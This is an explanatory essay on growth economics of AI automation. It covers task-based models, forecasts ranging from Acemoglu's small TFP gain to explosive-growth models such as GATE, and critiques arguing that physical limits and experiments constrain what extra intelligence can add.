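Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but accumulating more machines lowers it, because the work they do becomes abundant and cheap while human work stays scarce.

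The formula implies that automation has the same effect as making each worker more productive and each machine less productive, because firms spread the same machines over more tasks and concentrate the same workers on fewer. Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour.

Suppose engineers automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year. They would need about 300 years to get from none to 95 per cent, and they never quite finish. If automation is the only technical progress, growth of output per person approaches

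share of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

which is 2 per cent when σ is 0.5. Capital's share settles too. In units where each unit of capital does one unit of a task a year, its share with σ at 0.5 is one divided by the capital–output ratio. With the saving, depreciation and population growth of the Solow–Swan example, that ratio is 3 and capital's share is one third. People end up with two-thirds of all income for doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks.

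If automation is too fast for investment to keep pace, however, capital's share approaches 100 per cent instead. Aghion and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume that machines never improve at the tasks they already do. When they add such improvement, steady growth and a steady capital share generally don't occur together. In one simulation, automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant, and growth keeps accelerating. In another, automation switches on and off every 30 years, and the results look roughly like recent American history, with a high capital share and slow growth. The simulations show that the economy could have been steady in the past despite a great deal of automation, but Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation to produce these results rather than measuring it.

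### Automating 95 and 100 per cent of tasks

Growth depends heavily on whether automation covers every task or stops just short of the last ones. Suppose two economies have constant populations and a σ of 0.5, TFP grows by 1.33 per cent a year, people save 24 per cent of output, and capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year. Both start with capital worth three years' output. Machines do every task in one economy and 95 per cent of tasks in the other, where the human tasks initially account for 5 per cent of spending.

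| Years from the start | Growth with 95% of tasks automated | Workers' share of income in that economy | Growth with 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 5% | 4.3% |
| 25 | 5.9% | 13% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 37% | 11.9% |
| 75 | 2.6% | 64% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 77% | 26.7% |

The two economies are hard to tell apart at first. Then, in the partly automated economy, the 5 per cent of tasks that need people become the binding constraint, their price rises, and growth falls towards 1.33 per cent, the rate at which TFP improves. In the fully automated economy, every improvement in technology makes machines better at producing more machines, so growth keeps rising.

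Even the economy with 95 per cent automation produces about 15 times as much after 50 years as at the start, compared with 47 times in the other economy and 2.7 times under ordinary growth of 2 per cent. The comparison assumes that nobody automates the last 5 per cent, though the rising price of that work would give firms a growing incentive to try. How much unautomated tasks hold back growth in practice depends on σ and on those tasks' share of costs. Jones and Tonetti later estimated that the acceleration would be "remarkably slow".

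### Automated research

Aghion and colleagues apply the same method to the idea production function, dividing research into tasks. With σ below 1 and φ below 1, a one-time increase in the share of research tasks that machines do has only a level effect, because the tasks left to human researchers still limit discovery. With σ at 1, the same increase raises growth permanently. With σ above 1, research doesn't need people, and accumulating machines can make output infinite in finite time without any further automation.

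Continuing automation can sustain growth even with σ below 1. If λ is 1 and engineers automate a constant share of the remaining research tasks each year, then

long-run growth of E = [ growth of R + share automated each year / (1 − σ) ] / (1 − φ)

where E is the stock of ideas and R the number of researchers. Suppose σ and φ are both 0.5 and the number of researchers has stopped growing. Without automation, growth would fade to zero. Automating half a per cent of the remaining research tasks each year is enough to keep it at 2 per cent, and automating 2 per cent of them raises it to 8 per cent. Each researcher works on fewer and fewer tasks, as if the number of researchers were still growing.

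The formula holds only if the stock of research machines grows faster than this effective human effort, which happens if φ is positive. If φ is −2, as Jones's estimates for the whole economy suggest, output grows too slowly to pay for enough machines, and research runs short of equipment instead of people unless machines also get much cheaper.

### When growth has no limit

The fully automated economy in the table, where Y = A × K, shows one way for growth to increase without bound. Its growth rate is the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, plus the growth rate of A. The first two terms also appear in the case of perfect substitutes. Growth rises for as long as A does, but output is still finite at every date.

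Output can become infinite in finite time if machines do all the research. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that this happens if φ is positive in the case where production uses labour and ideas. In a simplified version of their model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to E^φ. If φ is 0.5 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year, it reaches 4 per cent after 50 years and 20 per cent after 90, and becomes infinite after 100. In this simplified version, growth stays constant if φ is zero and declines if φ is negative.

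Infinite output is physically impossible. Trammell and Korinek interpret these results as describing a path that an economy might follow until it runs into limits such as land or energy.

If σ is exactly 1, even partial automation can be enough. Let output be E^θ × K^α × L^(1−α), where θ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and let β be the share of research tasks that machines do. With a constant number of people, output becomes infinite in finite time if

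θ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

The first fraction is the percentage by which 1 per cent more ideas eventually raises the capital stock, and the second is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capital eventually raises the stock of ideas. If their product exceeds 1, a 1 per cent increase in ideas eventually leads, through capital, to a further increase in ideas of more than 1 per cent. If the product is exactly 1, growth is constant in the long run, and if it is below 1, growth fades.

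The following table applies the condition with θ at two-thirds, the value implied by the Solow–Swan example.

| φ | Production tasks machines must do if they do all research | Production tasks machines must do if they do half of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | More than 33% |
| 0 | More than 33% | More than 67% |
| −2 | More than 78% | More than 89% |

The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected a wrong step in the published proof of this condition. In December 2025 ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a simpler proof. Jones (2026) describes it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* as the elegant argument he wished he had found himself.

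The result depends on σ being 1. If σ is even slightly lower, any fixed set of human tasks eventually limits growth, so the result requires full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that reaches full automation on its own. Machines learn from data that accumulates as people use them, and although the data has diminishing returns and tasks are complements, machines can eventually replace people in every task. Output again becomes infinite in finite time. The dispute is therefore partly about σ and partly about whether there are tasks that machines will never be able to do.

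### Superintelligence and physical limits

Many predictions of very fast growth start from AI that improves itself, rather than from gradual automation. Aghion and colleagues model this by separating cognitive from physical tasks. Even if AI's productivity at cognitive tasks becomes infinite in finite time, the direct effect on output may be modest if physical tasks are essential, an assumption they regard as uncontroversial. The effect through research would be much larger if a superintelligent AI could keep finding better ways to do physical work.

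AI might not be able to accelerate economic growth. The best discoveries may run out, and AI would be searching for the same ones as human researchers, however much better it was at finding them. Some essential processes also face physical limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. Aghion and colleagues regard this as a warning, since the progress in computing did not accelerate economic growth.

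Nordhaus is less worried about physical limits. The energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the computers of the 1940s, and he argues that in theory the resources needed for other production could fall as fast as output rises. Computing is a favourable example, though, because a calculation needs almost no matter, unlike a house or a meal.

Incentives could also slow research down. If AI speeds up one stage of innovation but people have to complete another, each new product may be obsolete almost as soon as it appears. Firms would then have little reason to pay for the human stage. This problem arises only if some research still needs people, so full automation would remove it.

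### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus first circulated his paper in 2015 and published it in 2021. In his model, labour is constant, information capital such as computers and software improves by 10 per cent a year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 1.25. Growth accelerates slowly, taking about 70 years to become extreme. Capital eventually receives almost all income, but wages also rise, by 200 per cent a year in year 80. They rise because machines remain imperfect substitutes for labour, so a growing stock of machines keeps making workers more productive. In Hanson's model, wages can fall because machines take over people's jobs entirely.

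He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. He dated the singularity to the year when growth would pass 20 per cent.

| What would rise, or be high | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour, above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
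| Capital's share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | Slowly falling since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| TFP growth outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

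The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that statistics miss many of the benefits of digital technology. If firms were getting much better computing than the data recorded, measured productivity should have surged in the industries that use computing.

Only two of the six tests pointed towards acceleration, and both are weak evidence for it. Part of the rise in capital's share may reflect housing or measurement error. Nordhaus's dates are weaker still, because he got them by extending past trends, which would miss the acceleration he was looking for. The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration had begun by 2014, but much weaker evidence about a technology that might quickly become able to do tasks no earlier machine could.

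Nordhaus intended the tests to give early warning, according to the opening of his published article, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024). More recent figures could change the result for productivity. Fortune (2026) reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that the recent improvement comes with falling hours of work, whereas rising output led the boom of the 1990s. Falling hours could result from a weak economy or from firms replacing workers with AI, so they don't settle the question. One good year also can't establish the continuing rise in productivity growth that Nordhaus's model predicts.

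Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the six indicators, but cautions that positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth without proving that it was coming. Faster TFP growth across industries that use AI but don't produce it would be much stronger evidence than a rise in information capital's share, which a boom in building data centres would cause whether or not the AI turned out to be useful.

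## Forecasts from a tenth of a point to thirty per cent a year, 2021–2026

Published forecasts of what AI will add to growth differ by a factor of about 400. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.07 percentage points of extra total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year for ten years. In several models by people who study AI, the world economy grows by 30 per cent a year or more. Most of these forecasters divide the economy into tasks and ask which ones AI can do. The low forecasts include only the savings on work that people already do, while the high ones also include the extra workers firms could build and the discoveries those workers could make.

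### Adding up cost savings

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a small part of the economy becomes more productive, TFP rises by the improvement multiplied by that part's share of total costs. Suppose handling insurance claims accounts for 1 per cent of all costs and software makes it 20 per cent cheaper. The economy then saves 0.2 per cent of its costs, and TFP rises by about 0.2 per cent. In competitive markets people earn what their work is worth elsewhere, so the wages saved measure what the freed workers can produce in other jobs, and the calculation does not require knowing how the tasks fit together.

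The theorem holds only for small changes. For two cases, the table compares its estimate of the rise in output with the exact rise given by the CES function, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| What gets cheaper | Hulten's formula | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 5% of costs, by 27% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Tasks with 60% of costs, by 90% | 54% | 117% | 188% | 298% | 540% |

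Acemoglu's assumptions are close to the first row, where σ hardly matters. His low forecast therefore depends on AI changing few tasks, and those only moderately, rather than on weak links.

He multiplies four numbers. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and get a result about ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
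| Share of those tasks worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Extra TFP growth a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The largest difference is in the first row, partly because the sources define exposure differently. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that counted a job as exposed if a language model could greatly shorten some of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel took theirs from a study that compared AI with the abilities each job needs, which gives a much higher figure. That study also measured the share of tasks rather than the share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

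The 23 per cent in the second row comes from research on computer vision, which found that, at the costs of the time, American firms would save money by automating only that share of the suitable tasks. Acemoglu in effect assumes that AI will get no cheaper in ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which raises the figure to about half. Their assumption is more plausible, although computer vision may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI.

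The cost savings in the third row come from experiments with programmers, analysts and customer service staff. Acemoglu left out the programmers, who had the biggest gain (56 per cent), because their task was so narrow. All the experiments used AI models from 2023 or earlier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI, of the longest software and research tasks that models complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace it grows about 300-fold in three years, so a ten-year forecast based on what AI could do in 2023 quickly goes out of date.

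Aghion and Bunel checked their result against earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent a year in the electricity era, a gain of 1.3 percentage points, and American growth rose by 0.8 points when computers and the internet spread. A similar wave from AI would add about as much. They expect growth to slow again once firms have adopted the technology, leaving productivity at a higher level.

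Other forecasts of this kind mostly fall between these two or a little higher. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* allows for industries buying from one another and forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used the Claude model's own estimates of the time it saved people to forecast a gain of 1.8 per cent a year in labour productivity, or 1.1 per cent in TFP according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*. The company later halved its forecast after counting how often Claude failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Haskel and Corrado cite a range from 0.12 to 3.5 points of labour productivity growth, and note that most such studies use this "task accounting".

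Task accounting cannot produce explosive growth whatever numbers go into it. If AI could do every task, firms used it for all of them and it cost nothing, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57 per cent over ten years, or 4.6 per cent a year. The formula values the labour that AI saves at today's wages. It leaves out new ideas and the possibility of building a billion more workers. Aghion and Bunel say that automated research could raise growth permanently, but they don't put a number on it. They also warn that growth could be held back because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new competitors out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy after setting aside its most important channels. That is a fair criticism of how people use his number, but less fair as a criticism of the number as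 an estimate of savings on existing work.

### Counting extra workers

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth started from the world economy's long history, for most of which better ideas allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. Davidson argued that AI could restore it, with ideas leading to more AI systems and those systems producing more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that he put the probability of AI bringing growth of 30 per cent a year by 2100 at more than 30 per cent.

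In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu turned this into three arguments. They count growth as explosive only if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent within a year, so recovery from a disaster does not count.

Their main argument concerns returns to scale. If AI can replace workers, people can produce every important input by investing, and because ideas are nonrival, doubling all the inputs can more than double output. Let γ be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that people can produce rise by 1 per cent. Growth then keeps accelerating if

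λ/(1 − φ) + γ > 1

where λ and φ are the exponents in the idea production function. Using the estimates by Bloom and colleagues of how much harder ideas are getting to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that γ need only be above 0.68. If land and natural resources earn 5 per cent of income, γ is about 0.95, well above the threshold. The result therefore survives steeply diminishing returns to research. It does require machines that can replace people in nearly everything.

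A second argument needs no new ideas at all. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with American levels of capital and labour, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs no more than

$150,000 × ι^(10/7)

where ι is the saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and work out that computers with the same capacity would cost about $15,000. A saving rate of 20 per cent is then enough, or 40 per cent if the equipment wears out quickly. But that price buys only a mind. They mention that an industrial robot for spot welding costs about $100,000. Adding that to the price of every worker would raise the required saving rate to 83 per cent, so the argument works for cognitive work long before it works for physical work, unless robots get much cheaper.

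The third argument is that a level effect can look like explosive growth if it happens fast enough. If output rises tenfold over eight years, it grows by an average of 33 per cent a year.

Most of their paper examines objections. They take regulation most seriously, but think that holding growth down would require governments worldwide to cooperate for a long time, against strong incentives and while AI keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban on advanced AI would last, but a weaker reason to dismiss ordinary rules about construction, medicines or land, which slow growth in each country without any cooperation.

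Other critics point to production bottlenecks or physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these critics rarely say how much growth the limits would allow. A limit that stops output at a hundred times today's level would still leave room for 17 years of growth at 30 per cent a year. Another objection is that customers prefer things made by people. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that this underrates AI that can do a wide range of work well. That seems right for most goods, but less so for a concert or a religious service, where the performer or priest is part of what people come for.

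They put the odds of explosive growth this century at only about even because the forecast applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

### The GATE simulations

The research group Epoch AI built a model, *GATE* (2025), to see how quickly such growth could arrive. In the model, spending on chips and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. The extra output then pays for more chips and research.

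Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to be able to do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. This surprised them, because the GATE model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.606.

The reason is that complements limit the level of output, and the limit can be fairly high. If AI does a share m of tasks and its work on them becomes unlimited, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by a factor of at most

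(1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ))

once capital has adjusted. If displaced workers stop working instead, the exponent is −σ/(1−σ) and the ceiling is lower.

| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling if displaced workers change tasks | Ceiling if they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |

A 2.5-fold rise is growth of about 20 per cent a year if it takes five years, but only 3 per cent if it takes thirty. Peak growth therefore depends less on how many tasks AI can do than on how fast the economy puts AI to work on them. In GATE, the only source of delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it is the cost of expanding capital quickly. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms and the robots needed for manual work.

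GATE's default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. The model sets investment at the level a planner with perfect foresight would choose, and since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, bringing full automation forward is worth almost any price. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less. They suggest that investment may be too low, but because the model is so far from the facts in its first year, it is weak evidence about later years.

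They then added three obstacles: developers who capture little of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never find other work. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. GATE also omits some things that would speed up growth, including technical progress outside AI.

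### Feedback among software, hardware and the economy

In GATE, AI improves through spending, but it does not do AI research itself the way many people in the industry expect it to. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software speeds up chip design, better chips run more AI researchers, and higher output pays for more of both. They call growth explosive when it keeps accelerating, rather than when it reaches a particular rate. In their calibration, growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13 per cent of tasks.

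A simplified version shows how the number can be so low. Suppose AI does a share m of the tasks in research and production, and σ is 1. Then 1 per cent more effective compute adds m per cent to the work done in every sector. The table shows how much 1 per cent more work in each sector eventually adds to effective compute.

| Sector | Eventual rise in effective compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.2% | An estimate from computer vision |
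| Hardware research | 5% | Chip density, with φ at 0.8 |
| Production | 1% | Higher output pays for more chips |
| Other research | 0.3% | The whole economy, with φ at −2 |
| Total | 7.5% | |

One per cent more effective compute therefore leads to a further rise of 7.5 × m per cent. When m is above 13 per cent, that rise is more than 1 per cent, and each round of improvement is larger than the last. Most of the 7.5 comes from hardware, so if chips became only half as useful as their density suggests, the threshold for m would rise to 20 per cent.

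By the same arithmetic, a little automation in other sectors can matter. Tadepalli lists an estimate from computer chess of 0.83 per cent for the return to software research, instead of 1.2. At that return, AI that did all software research and nothing else would produce a burst of progress that faded. If it also did 5 per cent of the work in the other sectors, the total would be 1.15 and progress would accelerate. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues with full automation of software research and 5 per cent elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

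All of this depends on σ being 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which no task is a weak link. AI that does 13 per cent of research tasks can then raise research effort without limit, even if people do the other 87 per cent no faster. If σ is lower, research effort has a ceiling. By the formula used for GATE, the ceiling is 4 times the original level if σ is 0.9, and 1.3 times if σ is 0.5. The feedback would then stop soon after it began, so a threshold of 13 per cent would mean little.

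Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, since each newly automated task raises the limit that bottlenecks impose. This is correct in theory, but the result then depends on a forecast of how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, rather than on a low threshold that AI may already have passed.

### More minds or better minds

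In most of these models, enough ordinary researchers can replace any exceptional one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The equation also implies that many copies of a weak AI model can replace a strong one.

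Adding researchers may not be enough, even if they are equally able. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because people can divide research into only so many useful pieces at once. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but perhaps later.

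Tadepalli separates improvements in AI's efficiency from improvements in its capability. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on tasks that AI can already perform, so higher efficiency is like having more researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more and more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

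Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Each year, the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5, while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the one doubling needed for progress to sustain itself.

The capability estimate uses METR's task lengths. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in these lengths to better software, and estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. Each doubling of research effort therefore raises the ceiling set by human work about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because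 the input ranges reflect only how much published estimates disagree. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit is more robust, and holds in 80 per cent of the simulations.

The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training, and a shortage of either could slow progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power and data among the possible limits. Tadepalli's capability measure also assumes that tasks differ only in length, so that an AI model able to do every eight-hour task is progressing towards hundred-hour ones, but a research problem may be hard for reasons other than its length.

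Ord argues that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as a lower bound, since AI developers could also work on making systems more intelligent. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Chess programs' ratings have risen steadily while their odds of winning have risen exponentially, so the same progress can look constant or accelerating depending on the measure. Even an infinite task length on METR's test would mean only that a model never failed at that kind of task.

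He also points out that each generation of AI takes time to build. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no generation can take less than a month, speed eventually doubles every month, so it rises 4,096-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

None of these models includes the value of discoveries that no number of present-day researchers could make. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman ability among the main open questions. If such discoveries include cheap robots or far better ways to make chips, forecasts based only on the number of workers are too low. If the hardest remaining problems need years of experiments, a better mind would reach the same experiments sooner but still have to wait for the results.

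## The claim that intelligence is overvalued, 2008–2026

Some critics think that forecasts of very fast growth start from the wrong input. They argue that other inputs are scarcer than intelligence, so extra intelligence adds less to growth than people in AI believe. This argument, the overvaluation critique, began as an objection to predictions of a sudden technological leap, and by 2025 it had been expressed as a formula.

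### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputed the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve scientific problems just by thinking about them. He quoted a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders custom proteins from online laboratories and, two days later, uses them to build advanced nanotechnology. Kelly agreed that such an AI would probably exist one day, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared.

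He argued that no amount of reading would reveal how cells age, because researchers have not yet run the necessary experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, so his argument rules out less than it seems to. It is a good reason to doubt a transformation within a week, but a weaker reason to doubt growth of 30 per cent a year, because an economy growing at that rate still takes 2.6 years to double, which leaves time for many experiments. Part of the scenario has also come true. Fukuyama credits Google DeepMind's AlphaFold with solving protein-folding problems that had seemed out of reach, although AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades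 measuring.

Kelly later wrote in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* that clever people put their own success down to intelligence and so expect more intelligence to bring success in everything. Fukuyama makes much the same point about Silicon Valley. This may explain why people in AI would overvalue intelligence, but it doesn't show that they do, and a political scientist like Fukuyama could overrate politics for the same reason.

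### Marginal returns to intelligence

The question became more precise in October 2024, when Amodei borrowed an idea from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". He had in mind an AI system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed that five things would limit what it could do.

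| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials change slowly |
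| Physical laws | Every computation needs some minimum amount of energy |

Amodei rejected both the idea that AI would transform the world within days and the idea that superhuman intelligence would add very little. He expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI a great deal at first, and less as it finds ways around them, for example by developing tests on cells in a dish to replace animal experiments.

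He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, accounts for more than half of progress in the field. He believes these discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Successful projects were often small and cheap, so money was not the main constraint.

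These observations have other explanations. A scientist who has made one famous discovery finds it easier to get staff and equipment for the next. In the World Economic Forum's *AI is only half the solution to economic growth* (2026), the law professor Richard Gold blames such delays on how people organise science. Four journals rejected the paper in which Francisco Mojica identified CRISPR as a bacterial immune system. Katalin Karikó's university demoted her in 1995 because she could not win grants for the mRNA research that later brought her a Nobel Prize.

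Gold concludes that no amount of additional intelligence would have changed either outcome. That goes too far, because cheap AI researchers could pursue ideas that no committee will fund, at least where the work needs little equipment. But his examples do weaken the case for attributing a 25-year delay to a shortage of intelligence.

### Fukuyama's premises

In October 2025 Fukuyama published a broader version of the critique. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will surpass human intelligence in some respects, and he expects it to raise productivity a great deal, for instance through robotaxis. What he doubts is growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. His argument has five premises:

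- Humanity already has more cognitive ability than ever before, so a lack of it is not what limits growth.
- Growth depends on making physical objects, and a machine that produces plans does not produce objects.
- Designers of physical products have to build something, see it fail and try again.
- The planet's resources are finite.
- Cities in poor countries lack services such as clean water for political reasons, since engineers already know how to provide them.

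The premises are largely independent, so one can be wrong without affecting the others.

### More brainpower than ever

Humanity's combined cognitive ability is at a peak, but so is its stock of machines, roads and power stations. If a record total meant that an input was not scarce, physical capital could not be the constraint either. An input's total is not a measure of what one more unit would add. Suppose cognitive work and physical capacity each account for half of costs, and both have grown a hundredfold over the past few centuries. Another 1 per cent of either would still add half a per cent to output, as it did at the start.

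Research is an input that can be both plentiful and scarce. Gold's World Economic Forum article quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the American growth of the 1930s now takes 41 times as many researchers. Research effort can therefore be at a record high and still fall short of what faster growth would need, though each extra researcher also raises growth far less than in the 1930s. So the premise is true, but it does not establish whether more intelligence would raise growth by a little or a lot.

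### Making things

Fukuyama thinks recent decades have given people the wrong idea of how technology spreads. Google and Meta could grow quickly because software needs few new physical devices, while companies that make physical goods run into diminishing returns much sooner.

The business writer Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, compares Amodei's vision of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with Los Alamos, the laboratory where leading physicists designed the atomic bomb. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants in Tennessee and Washington that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

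A cost share of 4 per cent means that the project would have been 4 per cent cheaper if the laboratory's work had been free. It doesn't measure what the work was worth, because the plants would have had no purpose without a design for a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without the scientists, or by the scientists alone. Much of the other 96 per cent also paid for cognitive work, since engineers had to design the plants. The example is good evidence that thinking and building are complements, but it does little to show that thinking is unimportant.

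The AI in Fukuyama's essay is mostly an adviser that designs a better mousetrap, which someone else has to make. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials, giving instructions to people, and controlling robots and laboratory equipment. An AI that schedules deliveries and crews well could get more built with the same cranes and workers. If it also ran robots, it would add to the site's workforce, and physical output could grow along with intelligence.

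But someone has to make the robots first. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5 per cent a year. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months, which is a fall of about 75 per cent a year. Robots already make many things, so Fukuyama's claim that making a mousetrap lies beyond any machine's control is too strong. A weaker claim, that the capacity to build has been growing much more slowly than AI, is well supported.

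### Trial and error

Fukuyama also argues that no superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave in the real world, so designers will always need to test them. Mukunda illustrates this with the first aeroplanes. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River in 1903 because a design that worked in small models failed at full size. The Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

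The wind tunnel also shows how good thinking can improve testing. It let the brothers test each wing shape without building a full-size wing and flying it. Better planning can make trials cheaper and reduce their number.

Suppose a new product needs 12 rounds of testing, and each round takes a month of thinking followed by a month of building and measuring, for a total of 24 months. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take 12 months, because building and measuring would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit on the gains from speeding up one part of a process Amdahl's law. But if AI also chose more promising designs, so that six rounds were enough, the project would take six months. Mukunda concedes that intelligence "might improve your hit rate", which matters a great deal in a process made up of many trials.

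Better designs cannot shorten the last necessary trial. For example, directly testing whether an implant lasts ten years takes ten years. Amodei accepts that some projects may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence could reduce, though people might find an indirect measure that gives the answer sooner.

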